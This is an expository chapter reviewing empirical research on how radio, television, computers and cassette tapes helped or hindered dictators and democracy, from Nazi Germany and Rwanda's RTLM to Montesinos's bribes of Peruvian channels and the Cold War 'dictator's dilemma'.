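That handover is close to an ideal test because control of the radio changed while the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated signal strength in each part of the country. They used local subscription figures to confirm that a stronger signal meant more listeners, then compared support for the Nazis in places with better and worse reception.

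From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast political news favourable to itself, and the Nazi vote then grew more slowly in areas with radio. In the five weeks between Hitler taking office and the election of March 1933, the last in which other parties could compete, radio instead increased the Nazi vote. It later helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities.

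This result is evidence against the claim that radio by nature favors either democracy or dictatorship. Radio slowed the Nazis while a democratic government ran it, but its effect reversed within weeks of a change of chancellor.

The election results also count against Goebbels's account of the Nazi victory. The party's vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, making it the largest in the country, while its opponents controlled the radio. The Weimar government used its broadcasting monopoly to support its own side, but this only slowed the Nazis' rise. Whatever drove millions of voters to Hitler during the Depression had a much stronger effect than government radio.

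Listeners' existing opinions mattered too. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts produced the most denunciations where antisemitism had deep historical roots, and reduced them where it had been weak. The same programme drove the two sets of towns further apart, contrary to Cantril and Allport's prediction that a common programme would make people feel alike.

### Father Coughlin and New Deal relief

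Radio also gave a demagogue a large audience in the United States, which had no propaganda ministry. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, moved from sermons to politics when the Depression began. CBS picked up his programme in 1930 and dropped it a year later, after which he bought time from individual stations and built his own network. By the mid-1930s, about 30 million people listened each week. He first supported Franklin Roosevelt, with the slogan "Roosevelt or Ruin". By 1936 he was denouncing the president as a liar controlled by bankers and communists, and had helped to found a third party to oppose him. Later in the decade he broadcast open antisemitism.

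Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured how Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote. A county's reception depends partly on its distance from the transmitter, which may be related to its vote for other reasons. Wang therefore calculated the signal each county would have had if the earth were smooth, and used only the remaining variation, which depends on the hills in between. Of Coughlin's 33 stations in 1936, 25 had already carried him in 1933, when he supported Roosevelt, so he can't have picked those 25 to hurt the president.

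A one-standard-deviation increase in the signal strength of stations carrying Coughlin, roughly the gap between a county with average reception and one with distinctly good reception, cut Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about 2.4 percentage points. The effect was larger where more Catholics lived. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect, so the cause was his programme rather than radio in general. Cities with better reception of his later broadcasts were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, and counties with better reception bought fewer war bonds.

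Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936, so Coughlin's broadcasts came nowhere near changing the result. Wang also calculated that a further standard deviation of exposure across the country would have cost Roosevelt the 1944 election. I would not rely on that estimate, because nobody had that much exposure and Coughlin had been off the air for four years by then. How he left the air matters more for the question of control. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code against selling time for controversial programmes, and by 1940 hardly any station would sell him time. The private owners who had given him a national audience took it away. This protected the country from Coughlin, but they could just as easily have done it to someone with better views.

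Radio also had a less dramatic effect that fits the hopeful predictions much better. Strömberg (1999), in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, assumed that voters who hear the news are more likely to reward a politician who helps them and punish one who does not, so politicians who want to be re-elected should spend more on places with many listeners. He tested this on a large federal relief programme of the 1930s, in which state governors had much influence over how much each county received. A county where the share of households with a radio was 10 percentage points higher than in a similar county in the same state received about 6 percent more relief per person. The published version, Strömberg (2004), *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, confirmed that the effect was large after allowing for poverty and unemployment. Turnout was also higher where more people had radios.

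This design is weaker than Wang's because households choose whether to buy a radio, and families who buy one may also be more likely to write to their governor. The direction of the result is still informative, because counties with many radios tended to be better off and would be expected to receive less relief, which was meant for the poor.

Strömberg's mechanism also depends on elections. Governors who want to be reelected have reason to treat informed listeners better. A dictator's subjects could be just as well informed but unable to vote him out.

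### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organized the murder of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu hardliners had founded a year earlier, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers, but few people in the countryside could read them, and radio was the only source of news for most of the population. A United Nations tribunal later convicted the station's founders.

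Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist, tried to measure how much of the violence the station caused. He used the location and power of RTLM's two transmitters to estimate the share of each village that could hear it, with software that predicts reception in squares of 90 by 90 metres. He then counted how many people from each village were prosecuted in the *gacaca* courts, Rwanda's community courts for genocide cases. His data covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

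The hardliners had probably put their transmitters where they expected the most sympathy, so comparing all villages would be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages only with others in the same commune (a district of about a dozen villages), and adjusted for distance from the transmitter and for each village's own altitude and terrain. The remaining differences in reception came mainly from whether a hill happened to block the signal. He also checked whether villages with better reception differed in other ways, such as population density or distance to a road, and found no significant differences.

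A one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM's coverage raised the number of people taking part in the violence by 12 to 13 percent. The government's station, Radio Rwanda, was much less extreme, and its signal had no effect on the violence. RTLM seems to have had the most influence in villages where few people had schooling.

He used these estimates to calculate that, nationally, about 51,000 fewer people would have taken part if nobody had been able to hear the station, or 10 percent of all those prosecuted. About 22,000 of them were members of militias. Only 6,000 of these militia members joined as a direct effect of reception in their own village. The other 16,000 joined because people in neighbouring villages could hear the station, which suggests that listeners recruited beyond their own villages. These are counts of participants, not deaths, and since organized groups did most of the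 killing, the station's share of the deaths could be quite different from 10 percent.

### Objections to the Rwandan estimate

Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station, not whether they listened. Unlike Adena and colleagues, Yanagizawa-Drott had no listening figures to check his measure against. Researchers in Zambia and Kenya have found that people carry radios to work in the fields, and Danning suggests that Rwandans did the same and may also have gathered in the few places with good reception. Many Rwandan farmers worked on hillsides, above the valley bottoms where the signal was poor. Danning cites one militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then told the neighbours what he had heard.

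This is a fair criticism of the estimate's precision, but it doesn't obviously imply that the true effect was smaller. If people in villages without a signal also heard the broadcasts, the two groups of villages were more alike than the map suggests, and comparing them will understate radio's effect. The objection is more serious if the errors follow a pattern, for example if families settled in valleys more often in the kinds of terrain where the software makes mistakes. Danning raises that possibility without showing that it happened.

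He also reports that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm reanalysed the data by commune instead of by village and found no significant link between the station's coverage and killing. I don't find this one very persuasive, because comparing whole communes brings back the problem Yanagizawa-Drott was trying to remove. Reception was better in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived and the rebel army that ended the genocide arrived first, so one would expect less killing there whatever was on the radio.

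In his own test, Danning fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more participants 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent without it. Knowing a village's reception was therefore nearly useless for predicting how violent it was. Radio could still have had an effect, because a 12 percent difference is hard to detect among villages that ranged from no prosecutions to several hundred.

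In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 confessed and sentenced perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide in 15 prisons in 2002. None named radio as the most important reason for taking part. Asked whether radio had led them to join the attacks, 85 percent said no. Most said someone had come to their house, or to a bar or market, and recruited them in person. Those who said yes tended to have committed more violence and were more likely to have led it, though Straus points out that they may have sought out the station because they already agreed with it.

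He also pointed out that most of the killing was over by early May, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. That evidence is thin, since only four of the surviving transcripts definitely date from the worst month. The station's range is also uncertain. According to Yanagizawa-Drott's technical data, the mountain transmitter was ten times as powerful as the one in the capital, but a radio technician told the tribunal that it was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, Yanagizawa-Drott's map of coverage is wrong.

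The survey and the village estimates differ less than the argument over them suggests. Fifteen percent of the perpetrators surveyed said that radio had led them to join, against Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10 percent. The survey could also miss some of radio's indirect influence, since a man recruited by a neighbour who had heard RTLM would truthfully say that the neighbour had persuaded him. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), published five years after the village estimates, Straus still held that radio's effects were marginal and conditional. He attributes the genocide mainly to the civil war that resumed after the president's assassination, a state that could mobilize people in every locality, and a long history of sorting Rwandans by ethnicity.

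## Television, informed voters and state control

Television was a one-way medium like radio, but with pictures. Between 1939 and 1964, American broadcasters predicted that it would make people better citizens, George Orwell imagined police using it to spy on people in their homes, and the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote that it would have brought Hitler down.

### Sarnoff, Orwell and McLuhan

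David Sarnoff ran the Radio Corporation of America, which made television sets and owned the NBC network. He introduced television at the New York World's Fair in 1939 as an art that would benefit all mankind. In a 1941 article, he predicted that it would unify the nation and make a candidate's appearance and sincerity matter more, since voters would see the candidate close up. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) quotes two executives at the rival network CBS who went further. Sig Mickelson, the head of CBS News, foresaw an "infinite broadening of the democratic process", and Frank Stanton, the network's president, foresaw a new direct link between Washington and the people. All three men worked for companies that sold sets or airtime. If they were right, people in a town with a new station should have learned more about politics, and voted more, than similar people in a town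 that didn't have one yet.

In Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), every Party member lives with a telescreen, a television that also transmits. The owner can turn it down but not off, and cannot tell whether the police are watching at any moment. Orwell said that something like the society in the book could arrive, not that it would. Read as a prediction about television, the novel implies that dictators would put cameras in people's sets and force them to leave the sets on. None did. Television sets in the communist countries only received broadcasts, and the secret police relied on informers and tapped telephones. But most of the novel's poor majority, the "proles", have no telescreen. The Party keeps them quiet with sport, crime stories, sentimental songs and trashy films. That part of the book is much closer to the evidence on real television.

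In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan wrote that Hitler would have vanished quickly if television had been widespread during his rule, and would never have risen if it had come first. He called radio a "hot" medium because it gives listeners so much detail that they have little to add. Television, with the coarse picture of the time, was "cool" because viewers had to fill in the gaps. He thought it therefore suited relaxed, low-key people and made intense ones look absurd. His claim about Hitler can't be tested, though the Nazis did start a television service in Berlin in 1935. Its small audience mostly watched in public viewing rooms.

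The claim implies that fiery dictators should have had trouble surviving once their countries had television. Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959, addressed the country on television for hours at a time, and ruled for almost half a century. By 1969 McLuhan was citing Castro as a leader who governed on television, in a kind of dialogue with viewers. In that version of the claim, television favors one style of dictator over another, so there is no reason to expect fewer dictators.

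### American turnout after television

The first American stations opened in the largest and richest cities, so simply comparing places with and without television would mix its effects with those of wealth and city life. Gentzkow avoided this problem by using two accidental delays in television's spread. The government stopped the building of new stations during the Second World War, and it froze new licences from 1948 to 1952 while it sorted out interference between stations. As a result, some places got television up to ten years later than others.

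Stations also reached about 100 miles, well beyond the cities that had attracted them. Newton County, Indiana, had no large town and only 27 people per square mile, but it was within range of Chicago and got television years before similar farming counties elsewhere. Gentzkow could therefore compare rural counties that got television early with those that got it later, using election returns from about 3,000 counties between 1940 and 1972.

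Turnout fell faster where television came earlier. In midterm elections, when voters choose Congress but no president, television cut turnout by about 2 percentage points for each decade after it arrived. In presidential years the estimated drop was about 0.7 points a decade, too small to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow calculated that by 1970 television had lowered midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, about half of the fall since the 1950s. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 4.1 to 9.5 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

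A national survey from the 1952 election suggests how this happened. Compared with similar people elsewhere, respondents in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have followed it on the radio. They were also about 25 points less likely to be able to name the House candidate they planned to vote for, which only 26 percent of all respondents could do. Before the election, they were no worse at naming candidates for senator or governor, whose statewide races were easier for a television station to cover.

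Television brought political news into the home, but the evening newscasts on NBC and CBS lasted only fifteen minutes until 1963, and by 1950 the average household with a set was already watching four and a half hours a day. Gentzkow argues that television made information slightly easier to get and entertainment much easier, so people switched from information to entertainment. By contrast, Strömberg found that in the 1930s turnout was higher in counties with more radios. Gentzkow suggests that one reason for the difference is that people could read a newspaper while listening to the radio. Network radio still carried about seven times as much scheduled news as network television in 1950 and 1955.

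Television's effects on political knowledge and on turnout are each more certain than the claim that people stayed home because they knew less. The survey covers a single year, so it cannot show that the same people knew more before they bought a set. Gentzkow also expected television to reduce knowledge and turnout most where one station's area contained many congressional districts, because the station could not cover all the races. Turnout did fall more in those areas, but knowledge of the candidates did not.

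Mickelson's prediction still failed in the United States, the country he made it about, but this does not mean that television favored autocracy. V-Dem's definition of an electoral democracy requires that all adults can vote, and Americans who stayed home in 1966 were free to vote in 1968.

### West German television in East Germany

During the Cold War, Western governments spent heavily on broadcasts to communist countries because they expected uncensored news to turn people against their rulers. East Germany looked like the best case for this theory. Its people spoke the same language as West Germans, and by the 1980s, 85 to 90 percent of them regularly watched West German television, which reported critically on East German politics.

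Hills and distance kept the signal from most of the Dresden district in the south-east. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this gap in reception together with formerly secret surveys by an East German youth research institute. The surveys covered 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, between November 1988 and February 1989. To encourage honest answers, the institute handed out unmarked questionnaires in groups and collected them in a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64 percent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere.

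A direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference in support for the regime. But critics of the regime may have been more likely to watch Western programmes, so Kern and Hainmueller used living outside the Dresden district as an instrumental variable. They estimated that West German television *raised* agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by roughly 0.2 points on a four-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in five moving up a step, for example from "largely disagree" to "largely agree".

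They considered two explanations. West German news also covered unemployment, crime and drug abuse, so it may have put viewers off capitalism. Viewers did report feeling slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The other explanation, which seems more likely, is that West German films and shows made a dull life more bearable. Access to them raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.4 on a five-point scale, more than twice the effect on attachment to West Germany.

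The instrument depends on Dresden differing from other districts only in its television reception. Kern and Hainmueller compared it with the other districts on consumer spending, housing, pollution and the 1946 election results and found nothing unusual. They also found a similar effect in a 1984 survey when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a north-eastern town with poor reception, though only 167 respondents lived there.

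People could lose their jobs for applying to emigrate, so applications are better evidence than opinions given to a state institute. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average of the eight districts surveyed. East Berlin, which could easily receive Western television, came second with 11.8, so television was not the only influence. A comparison of counties within the Dresden district, a few of which could receive Western television, is more convincing. From 1985 to 1988, counties without reception averaged about 6 applications per 1,000 residents, and those with full or partial reception averaged about 3.

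The East German leadership gradually reached a similar conclusion. In the 1960s its youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west. In the 1980s residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials begged the authorities to leave it alone. They reported that people were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country, though they had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted to keep the dish. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, lifted most restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

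### Television and the protests of 1989

The Politburo fell from power little more than a year later, so any support Western television gave the regime was not enough to save it. Many writers have argued instead that West German news helped bring the regime down by showing people in each town that others were already marching. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015) tested this in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television*, using a model of the signal in every county and records of 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. The records came mainly from the police and secret police, who had counted protests that newspapers missed.

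In Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), the three report that counties that could receive West German television were neither more nor less likely to see protests, after allowing for more than 20 other differences between counties. The result was the same before and after the Berlin Wall opened, and when they looked only at each county's first protest. Kern had already reached the same conclusion in an earlier study, described in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

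This is strong evidence against the idea that people marched because they had seen other towns marching on the evening news, but weaker evidence that television did not matter at all. News that reached Leipzig by television could travel to Dresden by telephone or West German radio, and then the counties without a signal would have protested too. The comparison also cannot measure the effect of things that influenced the whole country, such as Soviet policy, the state's debts or a single broadcast. On the evening of 9 November 1989, after an official garbled the announcement of new travel rules, West German television reported that East Germany had opened its border, and crowds went to the crossings in Berlin until the guards let them through.

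### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

Foreign entertainment made East Germans more content with their government. In Italy, entertainment television helped Silvio Berlusconi, a property developer, win power. He built the country's first large commercial television network, later called Mediaset, in the early 1980s, and some towns could receive it years before others. He entered politics in 1994 with a new party, Forza Italia, and became prime minister within months.

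Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that Italians with early access to Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset network were more likely to vote for his party in 1994, and that the difference lasted for five elections. Heavy viewers, meaning the very young and the elderly, accounted for the effect.

An earlier version of the study, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2015), compared towns that had Berlusconi's channels before 1985 with towns that did not. Until 1985 the network showed only light entertainment, with no news programmes to slant, and Berlusconi would not run for office for nearly another ten years. Propaganda therefore can't explain a gap that opened between the towns in those years, although his channels certainly helped him during his campaigns.

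Durante and colleagues suggest that the programmes changed the viewers. People who grew up with early access were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, which, they argue, made them more open to Berlusconi's populist appeals. The damage in Italy was therefore slower than in America, where television drew voters away from newspapers within a few years. People may also simply have liked a channel that had entertained them since childhood and given its owner some of the credit. The advantage had limits, since Berlusconi lost the elections of 1996 and 2006.

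### An independent channel in Russia

When a television channel broadcasts political news that a government would rather suppress, the effect can be large. In 1999 NTV was the only national television channel in Russia that the government did not control, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. It was not neutral, since its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, favored parties opposed to the Kremlin. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), the economists Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared the results of that December's parliamentary election in places with and without the signal. NTV's availability cut the vote for the government's party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

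In the United States, by contrast, *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) found that the conservative cable channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that got it. The effect was probably smaller because American voters had long-standing party loyalties and many other sources of news. In Russia, Unity was only about three months old, and NTV's viewers were comparing its coverage with that of state channels that all supported the government.

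Unity finished a close second despite NTV's coverage, and Vladimir Putin, whom it supported, won the presidency the following March. In April 2001, sixteen months after the parliamentary election, the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, the channel that had produced the largest of these effects.

### What Montesinos paid

Peru's government instead tried to control its television channels with bribes. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, secretly paid legislators, judges and media owners. He made many of them sign contracts and filmed them taking the money so that he could ruin anyone who betrayed him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) used these records to work out what each kind of support cost between 1998 and 2000, when Montesinos was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

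| | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | 10 more votes for a majority in a Congress of 120 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges, a rough guess | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

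A typical channel owner received about 100 times as much as a judge or a politician. McMillan and Zoido concluded that Montesinos saw television as the strongest check on the government.

The last column shows why the prices alone don't prove this. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition legislators, so none of them could demand much, and he bought 17 to be safe. Any one large channel could threaten to expose everything, so each could hold out for a share of what silence was worth to him. The bribes do show that he valued the channels' cooperation at $3 million a month or more. But they don't show the most he would have paid the judges, and he might have paid them far more if he had needed all of them. McMillan and Zoido make this point about bargaining themselves. It means that the ratio of 100 to 1 overstates the difference in danger.

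His other choices are better evidence that he saw the threat in television. He did not bribe the respected newspaper *El Comercio*, and on one of his own tapes he dismissed its print run of 80,000 and said, "What worries me is Channel 4", which reached two million people. He was also willing to risk a political backlash to control a channel. When Channel 2 began to report on torture by the intelligence service and on his income, the government stripped its owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own the station. This led to demonstrations in Lima and condemnation by the US House of Representatives. Ivcher later said that he had turned down $19 million.

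McMillan and Zoido think television is dangerous to a corrupt government because it lets viewers know what other people know. A Peruvian who heard about a bribe from a friend could not know whether anyone else had heard, and it is risky to protest alone. Someone who saw it on the evening news knew that millions of others had seen it too, and that those others knew the same. Under the contract that Channel 2's new management signed, Montesinos paid half a million dollars a month, mainly to keep news off the air. He reviewed each day's news before it was broadcast, and the channel needed his written permission to air anything about candidates or politics.

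Channel N, a cable station that belonged to *El Comercio*, stayed outside the system. It had only tens of thousands of viewers because most Peruvians could not afford the subscription. In September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, obtained a tape of Montesinos giving $15,000 to a legislator to change sides, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. Montesinos warned the other owners that if he fell, they would too. They broadcast the tape anyway, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. Fujimori had won a third term less than four months before the tape came out, in an election that many people thought he had rigged. He later fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

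## Computers, cassettes and the fall of communism

Communist governments owned their countries' radio and television stations, so they chose what went on the air. In the 1980s American officials began to argue that computers would be harder to control. They thought a state needed computers to keep its economy growing but couldn't control what people did with them.

### Shultz, Pool and Reagan

George Shultz, the US secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, made this argument in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 1985 and in two speeches the following year. In the Paris speech, *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, he said that communist rulers faced "an agonizing choice". They could allow the freedoms that technical progress depends on or fall even further behind the West. In the Harvard speech, *Progress, Freedom, and Responsibility*, he called this an "inescapable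 dilemma".

Shultz's main evidence was the photocopier. Communist governments kept copiers locked up because anyone with a copier could publish. He asked how such governments could make good use of the personal computer. He also expected science to depend more and more on large databases, so a state that rationed information would hold back its scientists. People in Moscow were already paying up to 300 rubles, then about $450, for smuggled videotapes.

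Other writers had made similar claims before him. Rex Malik implied in a 1984 *Computerworld* article that no centralized state could survive the information explosion. Marotta (1985), in *Computers and the Totalitarian State*, complained that the article rested on sweeping generalizations and on assumptions about the Soviet economy that nobody could check.

The argument later became known as the dictator's dilemma. It has three premises: economic growth needs computers, computers spread information, and information brings down closed regimes. To conclude that people will end up freer, one must also assume that whatever replaces a closed regime will be more open.

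| Premise | Cases that test it |
|---|---|
| Growth needs computers | The Soviet Union and Cuba, which had few |
| Computers spread information that rulers can't control | China, which adopted them on a huge scale |
| Information undoes closed rule | Eastern Europe and China in 1989 |
| What follows a closed regime is more open | Iran after 1979, and the countries that emerged from the Soviet Union |

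Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, made a more careful claim in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983). American law left newspapers almost entirely free but required broadcasters to hold licences and telephone companies to serve everyone. Pool saw that computers were merging these media, and he feared that regulators would extend the broadcasting rules to all electronic publishing. He thought devices favor freedom when they are cheap, scattered and easy to get, as small computers are, and favor central control when they are scarce. He expected laws and policies to settle the outcome, however.

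In a lecture at London's Guildhall on 13 June 1989, five months after he left office, Reagan predicted without such conditions that "the David of the microchip" would bring down "the Goliath of totalitarianism". The Chinese army had crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square nine days earlier. According to LBC/IRN's *Former President Reagan speech supporting Chinese protests* (1989), he also warned that nobody could bottle up the spirit of democracy once it was loose.

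The Berlin Wall opened that November, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. Reagan's prediction seemed so accurate that people began to credit these events to technologies that had hardly existed at the time. Jim Courter, a former congressman who ran a telephone company, said that the Internet was instrumental in bringing down the Wall (Carnegie Endowment, 2000), but the first website went up more than a year after the Wall opened.

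### Kedzie's study of email and democracy

Christopher Kedzie, a doctoral fellow at the RAND Graduate School in California, tried to test the idea statistically. *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity* (Kedzie 1995) reported his results, which he developed into a 1997 RAND study of the "emergent dictator's dilemma".

He measured democracy by averaging Freedom House's 1993–94 ratings for political rights and civil liberties. He measured connectivity by nodes per person on the four main networks that could exchange email: the Internet, BITNET, UUCP and FidoNet. (A node could be one computer or a whole organization.) On each network, a country scored 0 if it had no nodes and otherwise 1 to 4, depending on which quarter of the connected countries it fell into, for a possible total of 0 to 16. He left out countries with a million people or fewer.

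Connectivity correlated with democracy more strongly than any of the usual predictors. Its correlation was 0.16 higher than that of income per person, a favorite explanation among political scientists. When Kedzie controlled for income, schooling, life expectancy, population and the size of the largest ethnic group, each extra point of connectivity still went with a democracy rating about 5 percent higher. Of the other factors, only population was statistically significant, and larger countries tended to be less democratic. The relationship between connectivity and democracy was positive in every region, and clearest in the former communist countries, Africa and Latin America, where many regimes had recently changed.

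Kedzie recognized that causation might run the other way, since democracies might be more willing to let people use email. He tested this with two instrumental variables, literacy and telephone lines per person, because email was text sent over telephone lines. With these instruments, connectivity predicted democracy even more strongly, and democracy had no significant effect on connectivity. Kedzie acknowledged that wealth might also have produced both, since connectivity and income had a correlation of 0.84. A further model, which used schooling as an instrument for income, again favored connectivity as the explanation. He concluded that governments that suppressed the new technologies would have slower economic growth.

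These instruments are poor because both can affect democracy without email. People who can read can follow politics in newspapers, and people with telephones can organize without a modem. The estimated effect of email may therefore include the effects of literacy and telephones.

The timing also casts doubt on email as a cause. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia joined BITNET's European branch in 1990, after communist rule there had begun to collapse. The correlation was statistically strongest in the former communist countries, but in several of them political change came before most of the email.

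Kedzie compared different countries at a single point in time. *Income and Democracy* (2009) criticizes the use of this kind of evidence to argue that wealth makes countries democratic. Rich countries tend to be democracies, but the link disappears when researchers compare each country with its own past. Kalathil and Boas, in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, reviewed the statistical studies of democracy and the spread of the Internet up to the early 2000s and found no convincing evidence that one caused the other.

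### Why the Soviet Union collapsed

The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing, as Shultz said. It kept its distance from the American companies that dominated the industry, and Western export controls widened the gap. In February 1988 Shultz suggested that falling behind the West had largely forced the Kremlin to reform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Says U.S., Soviets May Be Nearing Better Ties*. If he was right, the dilemma worked much as he had described, because Soviet leaders chose openness to catch up.

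The Soviet economy had many problems that computers would not have solved. Planners set prices and output by decree, and the price of oil, a leading export, fell by about half in 1986. Growth had also been slow since the 1970s without endangering the regime.

Computers, which few Soviet citizens had ever used, were not the main source of the information that damaged the party. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, chose to loosen censorship, partly to pressure officials who were resisting his economic reforms. State-owned newspapers and magazines began to describe Stalin's crimes. In 1989 state television broadcast the sessions of a new, partly elected parliament, in which some deputies attacked the leadership. A different general secretary could have kept censorship in place, as Gorbachev's predecessors had done while the economy stagnated.

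*Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examined every democratization since 1800 and found that in more than two-thirds, rulers who were trying to prevent democracy made errors that weakened their hold on power. Gorbachev fits this pattern. He meant to strengthen the Soviet system, but each concession made the next harder to refuse.

Nationalism then determined how the state broke up. The Soviet Union consisted of 15 republics with their own borders and parliaments, and the freer elections of 1990 put supporters of independence in charge of several of them. Lithuania declared independence that March. In December 1991 more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union.

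A rough comparison of Hungary and Romania suggests that access to information was not the main cause of communism's fall. Hungary was among the most relaxed countries in the Soviet bloc, while Romania made people register their typewriters with the police. Yet the communists lost power in both countries within about four months of each other. Both governments, like East Germany's, faced a Soviet leader who would no longer send troops to save his allies. West German television does not seem to have set off the protests in East Germany either.

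Romania illustrates a different problem, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe also called the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler frightens people, the less they tell him about what they think. Nicolae Ceaușescu apparently learned how unpopular he was only when the crowd at a televised rally turned on him in December 1989, days before his death.

Computers did help some opponents of these governments. Kedzie quotes a writer's account of Czech students who coordinated the 1989 uprising by modem, which the secret police did not know how to tap. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, Boris Yeltsin's supporters sent email from the besieged Russian parliament building. The coup failed within three days, largely because troops would not storm the building, but it is hard to tell how much the emails influenced the troops. Kedzie treated such stories as anecdotes that needed a proper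 test.

### Faxes to China

Chinese students abroad faxed foreign news reports to offices, hotels and universities in China during the protests of 1989. They continued after the army had killed hundreds of people, and perhaps thousands, in Beijing. The faxes carried news that the state media were hiding, but the Communist Party stayed in power, probably because its leaders ordered the army to shoot and most of it obeyed. A shortage of information can't explain the party's survival, because people had already protested in hundreds of Chinese cities.

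In Paris in 1986, Shultz called China "a fascinating test" of whether a once-closed society could open. China's economy has grown more than tenfold since 1989, and its people now use computers and the internet widely, under heavy censorship. Shultz was probably right that a modern economy needs these technologies, but the Communist Party has allowed them for business while policing their political use.

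Cuba's government took the other option and largely refused the technology. It treated the Internet as a scarce resource and decided centrally who could use it, as Kalathil and Boas describe. The economy shrank by about a third in the early 1990s, after Soviet subsidies ended, but the Communist Party stayed in power for more than thirty years after the Soviet Union collapsed. China accepted the technology, and its regime did not fall either. Berghel (2016), in *The Dictator's (False) Dilemma*, calls the dictator's dilemma one of the more persistent Cold War memes and questions whether the choice was ever real.

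There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that better information always hurts a dictator. *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (Edmond, 2007) models a regime that falls if enough citizens act against it. Citizens don't know how strong the regime is, and the regime can pay for propaganda that makes it look stronger. They know it has a reason to exaggerate, but they may not be able to work out by how much. In the model, once the underlying information is good enough, the regime becomes *more* likely to survive. Roughly, people who trust their information rely on it heavily, so a regime that can tilt what everyone sees discourages all of them at once. The model is simplified, but it shows that better information doesn't necessarily undermine a dictatorship, even if all the citizens are rational.

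### Cassettes in Iran

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had already faced a version of the dilemma with a much simpler device, the cassette tape. His dictatorship censored the press and controlled radio and television. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric whom he had forced into exile in 1964, recorded sermons against the Shah on cassettes, and supporters smuggled them into the country. After Khomeini moved to a village near Paris in October 1978, his aides also read his statements over the telephone to people in Tehran, who taped and copied them.

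In *Small Media, Big Revolution* (1994), Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi and Ali Mohammadi, who lived in Iran during the revolution, contrasted the Shah's "big media" with the cassettes, leaflets and photocopies of his opponents. The cassettes were effective because the clergy could distribute them through an existing network of mosques, and listeners accepted the clergy's religious authority. Lawyers and writers who wanted a constitutional government circulated open letters, but more than half of Iranian adults could not read.

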